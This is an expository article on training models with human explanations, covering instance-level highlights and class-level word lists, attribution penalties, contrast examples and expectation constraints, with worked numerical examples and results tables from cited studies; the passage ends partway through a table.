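# Human explanations as training supervision at the level of the class and of the single example

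## How a model is trained on human explanations

Explanation supervision means training a machine-learning model on human statements of which features matter, as well as on labels. In ordinary supervised learning, a model processes many inputs labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the predictions match those answers. The labels don't show why an answer is right. A classifier of film reviews might learn to rely on words of praise and blame, or on the "8/10" that some reviewers put at the end, and both rules could fit the labels equally well. A person who also marks the words of praise steers training towards the first rule.

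This idea has several names, including explanation regularization and explanation-guided learning, the term used in the survey *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024). Some researchers favour explaining examples one at a time, while others favour stating general rules once. A third group doubts that a model has changed what it relies on just because its explanations now resemble the human ones.

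### One review, two forms of the same knowledge

A person can explain why the film review "Slow start but wonderful ending" is labeled "positive" by highlighting "wonderful ending". That highlight is a rationale, the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label. It is also an instance-level explanation, because it applies only to this review.

The same person could instead write a single list of words that tend to carry sentiment in any review, such as "wonderful", "slow", "dull" and "moving". A program then checks every word of every review against the list. In the review above, it marks "slow" and "wonderful" but not "ending". The list is a class-level explanation, which some authors call "task-level" or "global".

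Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *ER-TEST*. They merged two published sentiment dictionaries, AFINN and SenticNet, into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases and matched it against a collection of short film reviews. About 93% of the training reviews contained at least one listed word. For the remaining 7%, the model trained on the label alone.

Highlights and word lists differ in their use of context as well as in the effort they take. An annotator highlighting a positive review sees the whole review and its label, and leaves out "slow" because it does not support "positive". A word list marks "slow" wherever it appears, regardless of context.

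Lists also differ in how much information they contain. AFINN and SenticNet both record whether a word is positive or negative, but Joshi and colleagues kept only whether a word is on the list, scoring it 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. "Slow" and "wonderful" therefore get the same score, and the model has to learn from the labels which is positive and which is negative. A labelled feature includes the class, as when "puck" is tied to hockey. Other lists name features to ignore. For hate-speech detection, researchers have listed names of social groups ("Muslim", "gay") because classifiers tend to flag almost any text that contains them. The program then marks those words as unimportant and every other word as important, which is rather crude because even words like "the" count as important.

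Highlights and lists can't express everything a person might want to explain. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) point out that highlights convey only the importance of parts of the input. One of their examples pairs a sentence about a blond child kneeling on a couch with the claim that the child has brown hair. An annotator can highlight "blond" and "brown hair", but needs a written sentence, which Hartmann and Sonntag call a free-text explanation, to state that one rules out the other.

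### How a model yields scores to compare

To compare a model's explanation with a human one, researchers first need to get an explanation from the model. They usually use a feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a word or pixel, by how much it influences the prediction. Three attribution methods are common in this literature.

Input-times-gradient gives each feature $x_i$ an attribution of $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, where $S$ is the model's score for a class and the derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$ measures how fast that score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows why the multiplication matters, using a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second investment has the larger derivative,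 10 against 1.05. But if the investor puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the products are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so the first accounts for most of the capital. The product measures how much each investment contributes to the total, while the derivative shows where an additional dollar would add the most. A language model represents each word as a long vector of numbers, and summing the products over that vector gives one score per word.

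Attention weights already exist inside the model. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text in layers, and in each layer every word takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other words. Classifiers of this type usually add a summary token whose final state feeds the prediction, and the weights linking that token to the words serve as scores. Joshi and colleagues read them from the last layer. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, computes a weight from each word's vector $h_i$ and the summary token's vector $h_s$:

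$$a_i = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_s)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j \cdot h_s)}$$

If the five products $h_i \cdot h_s$ were 1, 0, 0, 2 and 1, the weights would be about 0.18, 0.07, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18. The weights always add up to 1, so two highlighted words can't both have a weight of 1. *X-MuTeST* uses the loss $-\sum_i R_i \log a_i$, with $R_i = 1$ for highlighted words. With two highlighted words, this loss is lowest when each has a weight of 0.5.

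*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for images. A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the maps respond to object parts but still keep their positions. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a map and averages these derivatives into a single weight for that map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet.

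These methods cover different parts of the model's computation. Attention from the final layer is a single-layer attribution. Input-times-gradient is a whole-network attribution, because its derivatives run from the output back to the input. Grad-CAM is between the two, because its derivatives stop at the chosen layer.

### The joint objective

Training on explanations usually means minimizing a sum of two terms:

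$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

The task loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The explanation loss measures how far the model's attributions are from the human target, and $\lambda$ sets how much this loss counts. The attribution method inside $L_{\text{expl}}$, the guided attribution, has to be differentiable because the training algorithm must compute how each parameter affects it.

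Here is the calculation for the five-word review, with invented attributions and a toy word list.

| | slow | start | but | wonderful | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's attribution | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Target from the highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target from the word list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One common explanation loss is the mean absolute error, the average gap between attribution and target. It is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6)/5 = 0.32 for the highlight and (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4)/5 = 0.24 for the word list. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, the task loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. With $\lambda = 1$, the value that Joshi and colleagues used, the total loss is about 0.54 for the highlight and 0.46 for the word list.

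The direction in which each target moves a word's score matters more here than the totals. The highlight and the word list both raise the score of "wonderful", but the highlight lowers "slow" and raises "ending", while the word list does the reverse. So the same person's knowledge trains the model in opposite directions on two of the five words, depending on which form it takes.

The choice of distance also affects which word scores training changes. For the same review, mean squared error is 0.156 against the highlight and 0.076 against the word list, and it most strongly corrects the words whose scores are furthest from their targets. Joshi and colleagues also tested a looser "order loss", which only requires every important word to outscore every unimportant one. This loss is already zero against the word list, since "slow" (0.6) and "wonderful" (0.8) both outscore "ending" (0.4), but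 it is above zero against the highlight because "ending" scores below "slow".

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced an early and influential method for training neural networks in general on human explanations. Annotators mark irrelevant features, and the loss penalizes the squared derivative with respect to those features. The method uses irrelevant features rather than relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's derivative should be, and for an input far from the boundary between classes it should often be small anyway.

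Researchers mostly set $\lambda$ by trial and error. Ross and colleagues generally used 1,000, which brought their two terms to a similar size. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tries nine values from 0.001 to 10 and chooses among them using validation data. A fairly small weight can change the attributions. In *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which guides Grad-CAM on medical images, the lowest nonzero weight raised one network's score for agreement with the marked regions from 0.140 to 0.553. Classification performance changed comparatively little across most settings.

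A model can be trained with rationales for only some of its examples. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the explanation loss only to posts that are offensive or hateful and have a human rationale. Harmless posts have nothing obvious to highlight, so the model learns only from their labels. Guidance can also be applied to attributions at a late layer instead of at the input pixels. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that this improved input-level attributions about as much as guidance at the input did on one localization measure, at up to twice the training speed.

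### Level and route

Methods for training on human explanations differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is the level of the explanation, since a person can explain a single example or make a statement about a whole class or task. The second is how the explanation enters training. Engineers can penalize the model's attributions, as described above, constrain its predictions directly, or change its training data. They can use each of these routes with explanations at either level.

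| | Penalty on attributions | Constraint on predictions | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | Scores in this review should match its highlight | Without the highlighted words, the model should be less sure of the label | Add a copy of the review that keeps only the highlighted words |
| Whole class | Scores in every review should match the word list | Most articles containing "puck" should come out as hockey | Use "puck means hockey" as a rule to label new articles |

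In the middle column, the upper cell is the idea behind the contrast-example method and the lower one the idea behind generalized expectation criteria.

The penalty of Ross and colleagues can use explanations at either level without a change to its formula. Their annotations form a grid with one row per example and one column per feature. The explanations are instance-level if each row has its own marks, but they amount to a general rule if an annotator marks the same columns in every row. Ross and colleagues applied such a rule to small synthetic images that a model could classify by either the corner pixels or the top-middle ones. The network always relied on the corners until they marked the corners as irrelevant across many examples, after which it used the top-middle pixels. They still objected to methods that allow only one mask for all examples, arguing that many features matter only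 in the context of particular inputs.

Gao and colleagues describe a second way to apply a class-level target through a penalty, which is to average the attributions over all examples and compare the average with one target. This is a looser constraint than matching a list against every review. If "wonderful" scores 0.2 in one review and 1.0 in another, the average is 0.6, so a target of 0.6 corrects neither score. The average also depends on which examples go into it, so an unrepresentative sample distorts the estimate of the model's global explanation.

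One way to use human explanations is to alter the training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) train an image model on views that contain only the object marked by a human mask. Another of their objectives removes the object and discourages confident predictions on what remains. They class this objective as data augmentation, but it also constrains predictions, so the boundary between ways of using explanations is not always sharp. An explanation of one example can also be turned into a general rule. Hartmann and Sonntag describe systems in which a person writes a sentence explaining one example and a parser converts it into a rule that assigns rough labels to unlabelled text.

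An experiment that compares highlights under an attribution penalty with a word list under a prediction constraint changes both the type of explanation and the method of using it, so its results can't show which change made the difference. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared types of explanation or methods of using them. In one of the two they cite, highlights and free text gave similar results, perhaps because the annotators were encouraged to reuse their highlighted words in their sentences.

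### Explanations as targets, inputs or priors

Hase and Bansal (2022), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, sort the methods differently, by the part an explanation plays in fitting the model. They start from a standard formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \; p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The formula selects the parameters $\theta$ that make the labels $Y$ likely given the inputs $X$, weighted by a prior $p(\theta)$ that favours some parameters over others. An explanation can serve as an extra target that the model must predict, as an extra input, or as a source for the prior. Attribution penalties belong with the priors because taking the negative logarithm of the formula gives the task loss plus $-\log p(\theta)$, and $\lambda L_{\text{expl}}$ serves as the $-\log p(\theta)$ term.

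Their diagrams also separate explanations by what each one covers. A "global set" covers the whole dataset, and the model uses the same set for every prediction. Other explanations each cover a single data point. These are hard to use at test time, because someone would have to write one for every new input, and free-text explanations often reveal the label. In between are per-label explanations, which a model generates for each candidate answer. Despite the name, each of these still concerns one input, whereas "puck means hockey" is a class-level statement.

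In a longer report of the same title, Hase and Bansal (2021) argue that the three roles are partly interchangeable. Suppose a student is fitting a line through points and a teacher wants a particular slope. The teacher can add an invented data point with a suitable label or change the student's prior belief about the slope, and either will produce the same line. They add that to use an explanation as a prior, someone has to supply an interpretation, which is a rule for what the explanation implies about the model. One such rule is that highlighted words should have high attributions, which the highlights themselves don't specify.

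### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Work on explanation supervision usually measures plausibility more narrowly, as agreement between the model's attributions and what people marked.

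An explanation can seem plausible even if it shows nothing that the model used. Suppose a team trains one network to classify reviews and a second network, on human highlights, to display reasons for the first network's answers. Given "Slow start but wonderful ending 8/10", the second network marks "wonderful ending", which any reader would find plausible, but the classifier may have used only the "8/10".

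A common test is to delete the marked words and measure how much the predicted probability drops. This drop is called comprehensiveness. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, and the marked words are "wonderful ending". Deleting them lowers the probability to 0.93, while deleting "8/10" lowers it to 0.55. The comprehensiveness of only 0.02 suggests that the displayed reason had little to do with the prediction. A companion measure, sufficiency, is the drop when only the marked words remain.

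An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would give a false account of how the model reached its answer.

The explanation loss measures how far the model's explanation is from the human marks, so lowering it makes the explanation more plausible by construction. A lower loss doesn't show whether the model now depends on the marked features. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanation nor human-provided labels. There is no settled way to run such tests, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language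 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

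## The case for explaining individual examples

Researchers who favor explaining individual examples argue that a label carries little information. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. Their film-review classifier had 17,744 features, one for each word or punctuation mark a review might contain, but each review had only one label, positive or negative. Any word in a positive review might deserve credit for the label, and an algorithm can only work out which words do by comparing many reviews. An annotator can hardly judge a review without noticing some reasons for her verdict, and she can record them by highlighting the text while they are still fresh in her mind.

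The same reasoning applies outside text. *Few-Shot Learning with Per-Sample Rich Supervision* (2019) gives the example of a radiologist who marks the areas of an X-ray that matter. The marks show where to look on that X-ray only.

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) prove that one explanation can be more useful than any number of labels. In their setting, a learner justifies each guess by pointing to an earlier example with the same label. If the guess is wrong, a teacher gives the right label and names a feature that separates the two examples. For instance, if the learner mistakes a horse for a zebra, the teacher might point out that the horse has no stripes.

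In the proof, each example is an infinite row of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at a fixed position that the learner doesn't know. The learner answers 0 every time, citing the all-zero row, until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the position that decides the label, and the learner makes no more mistakes. With labels alone, an adversary can keep choosing rows in which infinitely many of the remaining candidate positions hold a 0 and infinitely many hold a 1, so it can make the learner's answer wrong in every round.

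The gap is much smaller when the list of features is finite. With 1,024 positions, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. The rule in this proof is also a single feature that holds for the whole task, so a person could just as well state it once at the start. The proof therefore supports explanations in general more than explanations of individual examples.

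Wrong explanations weaken the guarantee. For a problem that can be learned with at most $d$ mistakes under perfect feedback, Bar Oz and colleagues guarantee at most $(k+1)d + k$ mistakes when the feedback is wrong in up to $k$ rounds. They show that no algorithm can do much better in general. For $d = 10$ and $k = 5$, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 65.

### Contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Let $x$ be the review as a list of word features, $w$ the weights, and $y$ the label, +1 or −1. Ordinary training finds the smallest weights that satisfy $y\,w \cdot x \ge 1 - \xi$ for every review. The slack $\xi$ lets a review fall short of the margin but adds a penalty.

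To use a highlight, they delete the highlighted phrase from the review, which gives a contrast example $v$. They then add a second requirement:

$$y\, w \cdot (x - v) \ge \mu(1 - \xi)$$

The classifier must be less sure of the label for $v$ than for $x$, by a margin $\mu$, because $v$ lacks evidence that the annotator found important. This constraint has its own slack variable and penalty weight.

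Suppose "Slow start but wonderful ending" is the only training review, each of its five words counts as 1, and there is no slack. The smallest weights that add up to 1 are 0.2 for every word. Deleting "wonderful ending" lowers the score by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. If $\mu$ is 0.7, that drop is too small, so the weights have to change.

| | slow | start | but | wonderful | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
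| Weights from the label alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weights with the contrast example | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

"Wonderful" and "ending" now contribute 0.7 between them, so the other three words need to contribute only 0.3. A new review that shares only "slow" and "start" with this one would score 0.2 instead of 0.4.

The constraint doesn't include "slow", and the word's weight falls only because the highlighted words now account for most of the total. An attribution penalty is stricter because it pushes the score of every unmarked word towards zero. Contrast examples let the classifier use unmarked text, which is appropriate when annotators were told not to go out of their way to mark everything.

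The method also needs no special software. Dividing the inequality by $\mu$ gives it the same form as the ordinary constraint, so Zaidan and colleagues could add $(x - v)/\mu$ to the training set as an extra example with the label $y$. In the toy case, this example has a value of about 1.43 for "wonderful" and "ending" and 0 for the other words.

### Results on film reviews

The experiment used 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One of the three authors, who knew whether each review was positive or negative, highlighted phrases in 1,800 of them, about 8.5 per review. The other 200 served as the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, adding the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. These figures are averages over nine runs with overlapping training sets. The difference was statistically significant, but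 it amounts to about seven reviews out of 200, and all the highlights came from one annotator.

Zaidan and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews to find out where the useful evidence was. Removing the highlighted phrases from the training text made accuracy on intact test reviews significantly lower than training on unaltered reviews did, and keeping only the highlighted phrases lowered it even further. So the highlights covered much of the usable evidence, but the remaining text was useful too. Cutting text also makes the training reviews less like the test reviews, which may explain part of both drops.

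Most of the benefit came from relatively few highlights.

| Training reviews | No reviews highlighted | Half highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

A classifier trained on 800 reviews, half of them with highlights, did slightly better than one trained on 1,600 reviews with labels alone. Keeping a random share of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in some of the reviews. An annotator who marks only a few obvious phrases may therefore be nearly as useful as a thorough one.

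### Words in context

The clearest argument for explaining single examples rather than making general lists is that the meaning of words depends on context. In the film review data, an annotator marked the phrase "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to see the film. On a word list, "flaws" would almost certainly count as negative. Zaidan and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that asked people to choose words that matter in general, outside any particular document. Their own annotators only had to mark text that supported the verdict of the review they were reading.

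However, a second annotator highlighted part of the same passage as support for a negative verdict. A highlight can record how one person read a sentence that others may read differently.

The 2007 classifier could also make little use of context. It had one weight for "flaws" across all reviews, so a highlight in a positive review raised that weight and a highlight in a negative one lowered it. A model has to process a word together with its neighbours, as transformers do, to benefit from how the word's meaning differs between reviews.

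Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tested highlights on a task that depends almost entirely on context. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one of their pairs, the first sentence describes a dog swimming towards a camera and the second describes a dog sleeping in its bed. The important words are "swims" and "sleeping", but neither indicates a contradiction without the other, so it would be hard to put them on a list of contradiction words.

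They trained BERT, an early transformer, on about 550,000 pairs with human explanations. Some explanations were highlighted words and others were written sentences, from which they took the words that also appeared in the pair. An added loss pushed the attention of BERT's summary token towards the highlighted or extracted words. BERT's final layer computes attention in twelve parallel heads, and guiding only the three most responsive heads worked better than guiding all twelve. The table gives average accuracy over 25 training runs.

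| Test set | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the same source as the training data | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI-hard, pairs that a model misjudges from the second sentence alone | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MNLI matched, from another dataset | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| MNLI mismatched, from the same other dataset | 72.52% | 73.36% |
| HANS, pairs on which simple rules about syntax fail | 56.83% | 58.42% |
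| ANLI, pairs that people designed to be difficult | 31.81% | 31.41% |

The gains are small, but the content of the explanations seems to have caused them. When Stacey and colleagues randomly shuffled the marks within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, below the model trained on labels alone. Guiding all twelve heads raised the share of attention on the first sentence and the separator after it from 23% to 51%. That could explain the gain on SNLI-hard, where a model has to use both sentences. DeBERTa, a later and stronger transformer, gained less from the explanations, going from 92.59% to 92.69% on SNLI.

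Context also matters in detecting hate speech. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) note that slurs can mislead a classifier, as the names of social groups can, because the communities they target use some of them as everyday words. They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and asked two or three annotators to highlight the parts of each hateful or offensive post that justified the label. Training BERT's attention to match the highlights raised accuracy from 69.0% to 69.8%.

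The effect on bias was larger. Mathew and colleagues measured how reliably the model scores a toxic post above a harmless one when both mention the same community, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined score for ten communities rose from 0.762 to 0.807. But the word-level agreement score between BERT's attention and the human highlights fell from 0.497 to 0.411 after training, so it's unclear whether better agreement with the highlights produced the improvement.

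A later method agreed with human rationales but did not improve on the bias measure. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a word-level agreement score of 0.651 on the same data, with accuracy at 69.6%. Its bias score was 0.714, lower than that of BERT trained on labels alone.

The HateXplain highlights also suggest a limit to the argument from context. The three content words that annotators highlighted most often in hateful posts occur in 30% of those posts, and the figure for offensive posts is 47%. A short list of words would therefore recover a good part of what the annotators marked, though it couldn't separate attacks from ordinary uses of the same words. Context also includes the reader, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) objects that researchers usually merge the highlights by majority vote, which erases reasonable disagreement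 about what is hateful and why.

More recent work on text has found no reliable gain. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four transformers on six datasets, using words marked as explanations. The marked words helped BERT recognise arguments on topics that were not in its training data, but results varied with the task and the model.

### Small training sets

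If highlights save an algorithm the work of comparing many examples, they should help most when there are few examples to compare. Tao and Shokri (2025) tested this on images in *Machine Learning from Explanations*. One dataset has simple drawings of "foxes" with triangular heads and "cats" with round ones, and the explanation is a small square over the tip of the triangle or the curve of the circle. Another has photographs of two blue bird species, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, which differ mainly in beak size, and the explanation is a square over the beak.

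Training alternates between two steps instead of adding an explanation loss to the task loss, because the two losses can pull the parameters in opposite directions. The first step updates the whole network on the labels. The second passes the image through the network's feature-extracting layers twice, once whole and once with everything outside the square blanked out. It then adjusts a single added layer so that the features of the whole image become more like those of the blanked one.

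| Training set | Labels only | Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 50 images | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| Fox or cat, 1,000 images | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Birds, 60 images | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The advantage of explanations over labels alone shrinks from about 16 points to 7 as the fox-and-cat set grows, as expected from the credit-assignment argument. Explanations also made networks agree more often. When Tao and Shokri trained ten networks on the same 50 drawings, pairs of networks gave the same answer 56% of the time with labels only and 93% of the time with explanations. They take this as a sign that many rules fit the labels and that explanations narrow the choice. To check that the networks had learned the intended rule, they removed the bodies from the test drawings. Networks trained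 on 50 explained drawings still told triangles from circles 77% of the time, compared with 59% for networks trained on labels only.

These are small networks on two-class problems, and two of the three datasets consist of geometric shapes. The reason is also the same for every image in a class. A person could say "look at the beak" once, and the individual squares add the beak's location in each photograph. That is an advantage for images, where the relevant part moves around and a program can't look it up by name. In the case of "flaws", however, the reason itself changes from one example to the next.

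Medical results are less consistent. In *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026) trained a network to classify a scan by comparing it with one, three or five examples of each of three classes. An explanation loss pushed the network's Grad-CAM heat maps towards regions that radiologists had marked. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

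| Scans | One example per class | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | +3.77 | +4.56 | +2.84 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.43 | +2.23 | +19.91 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | −1.41 | −1.66 | +11.08 |

On both sets of X-rays, the marks helped most with five examples and made results slightly worse with one, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. But the comparison is not a clean test of scarcity, because training repeats the exercise on many small groups of scans, up to 150 per pass, so the network may learn from far more marked scans than the one or five in the column headings.

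### Whether the marks are worth paying for

Someone has to make every mark, and could have spent the time labelling more examples. Zaidan and colleagues argue that marking adds little work, because a person labelling a review already has to read it and find some reasons, and then only has to make them explicit. They expected the extra work to be even smaller for tasks with fewer reasons per label.

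Even so, highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators. At that rate, 800 fully highlighted reviews take about as long as 1,600 that are only labelled. The highlighted set gave 89.3% accuracy and the labelled set 88.5%, a difference of fewer than two test reviews. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews would give nearly the same accuracy as highlighting all of them in about three quarters of the time, so these results support highlighting some examples more than highlighting every one.

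Tao and Shokri make a similar case, using crowdsourcing prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around part of an image. They argue that explanations are worth the extra cost because they cut the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten. A label and a box together cost four times as much as a label alone, so explanations save money only when they cut the number of images by more than a factor of four. For foxes and cats, 100 explained images would cost \$4.80 and give 79.9% accuracy, while 500 labelled images would cost \$6.00 and give 75.4%. With more data, labels alone are the better value, since 500 explained images would cost \$24 and give 87.4%, while 1,500 labelled images would cost \$18 and give 88.1%.

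The strongest recent evidence for the objection comes from Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025). In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, they trained a model on 87,252 pathology reports to identify where a cancer began. Adding 96,679 highlighted passages as extra training examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. They conclude that annotators should label more reports if accuracy is the goal.

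That comparison matches the number of items rather than the effort. The average highlight in this data is 14 words long, and the average report is nearly 600. Specialists also made the highlights while checking reports they had to read anyway. Metzner and colleagues used each highlight as a separate short document, without the contrast constraint, although guiding attention with the highlights had done worse in their preliminary tests. Their advice also depends on more reports being available. For a rare disease, as Tao and Shokri point out, there may be few new patients each year, and then a hospital can't label more cases instead.

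## The case for explaining whole classes

Annotators often repeat the same reason, as the HateXplain highlights showed. Someone highlighting a thousand articles about hockey would mark "puck" hundreds of times. Researchers who favour class-level explanations would rather have a person state such a reason once and let a program apply it everywhere.

Supporters of class-level explanations also expect a general statement to carry over to new data. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of bird photographs in which every picture of one species, the crested auklet, has a blue square on it. A mask covers only one photograph, but the statement "ignore blue squares" applies to all of them, including future ones. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore count one such statement as worth several masks.

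### Labelled features

Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, trained text classifiers on unlabelled documents and a list of labelled features, such as "puck" for hockey, without any labelled documents.

For each listed word, the method finds the unlabelled documents that contain it and averages the model's predictions over them. It compares this average with a reference distribution, which normally gives 0.9 to the class that the word indicates and divides the other 0.1 among the remaining classes. The 0.9 is a rule of thumb, and Druck and colleagues found that the method works well without precise estimates. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

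$$\sum_y \hat p(y \mid \text{puck}) \,\ln \frac{\hat p(y \mid \text{puck})}{\tilde p(y \mid \text{puck})}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the reference and $\tilde p$ is the model's average prediction. Suppose the classes are hockey and baseball, and an untrained model gives every article a probability of 0.5 for each. The term for "puck" is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training raises the average for hockey to 0.8, the term falls to 0.04, and at 0.9 it is zero. At 0.99 it rises to 0.14, because the reference assigns 10% of the articles that mention a puck to baseball.

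This term also changes the weights of words that aren't on the list. The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight for each class. Training pushes up the hockey weight of word $j$ by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x x_j\, p_x(1-p_x)\left(\frac{0.9}{\bar p}-\frac{0.1}{1-\bar p}\right)$$

The sum covers the $n$ articles that contain "puck". In each article $x$, $x_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs and $p_x$ is the predicted probability of hockey. The average of $p_x$ over these articles is $\bar p$. For the untrained model, $p_x(1-p_x)$ is 0.25 and the bracket is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so their product is 0.4. If there are four such articles and "puck" occurs once in each, its push is 0.4. If "goal" occurs once in three of the four, its push is 0.3. If "inning" occurs in none of them, its push is 0.

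A second penalty, on the squares of the weights, tends to spread weight across words. An article containing both "puck" and "goal" gets the same score whether their weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, but the squares add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. So "goal" gets some weight too, and an article that mentions a goal but no puck gets a score that favours hockey.

Druck and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the full method with a version that could use only the listed words. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, proposed candidates for the list, and a simulated annotator with access to the true labels kept the ones clearly tied to a class. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

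| Task | Words kept (average) | Listed words only | With co-occurring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 11 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Medicine or space | 14 | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| Twenty newsgroups | 270 | 0.585 | 0.667 |
| Positive or negative film review | 5 | 0.607 | 0.623 |

Eleven labelled words were enough to separate baseball from hockey fairly well, and real annotators labelled words several times faster than documents. But co-occurrence can mislead. If one person writes many of the posts that mention a puck, their name gains weight just as "goal" does.

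As with attributions, a constraint on the average is looser than one on each document. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) contrasts a constraint on the average with an earlier method that made every example match the reference distribution. Suppose ten articles mention a puck, and nine are about hockey and one is about baseball. A model that is certain and correct about all ten gives hockey an average probability of 0.9, so it satisfies the constraint. The earlier method would push every article towards a 0.9 probability of hockey, including the one about baseball. The averaged constraint is therefore better suited to general statements that have exceptions.

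### Lists of words to ignore

A general statement can also name features that shouldn't count. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" only 0.085. To correct this, they listed identity terms and added an explanation loss that penalizes the squared attribution of only those words. With this penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

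They compared this with replacing every identity term with the same placeholder, so that the model's input no longer shows which group a comment mentions. The table includes a test on sentences built from templates, such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___". On this test, AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence scores above a harmless one. The false-positive gap is the sum, over all identity terms, of the absolute difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

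| Training | F1 on real comments | AUC on templates | False-positive gap on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Identity terms replaced | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
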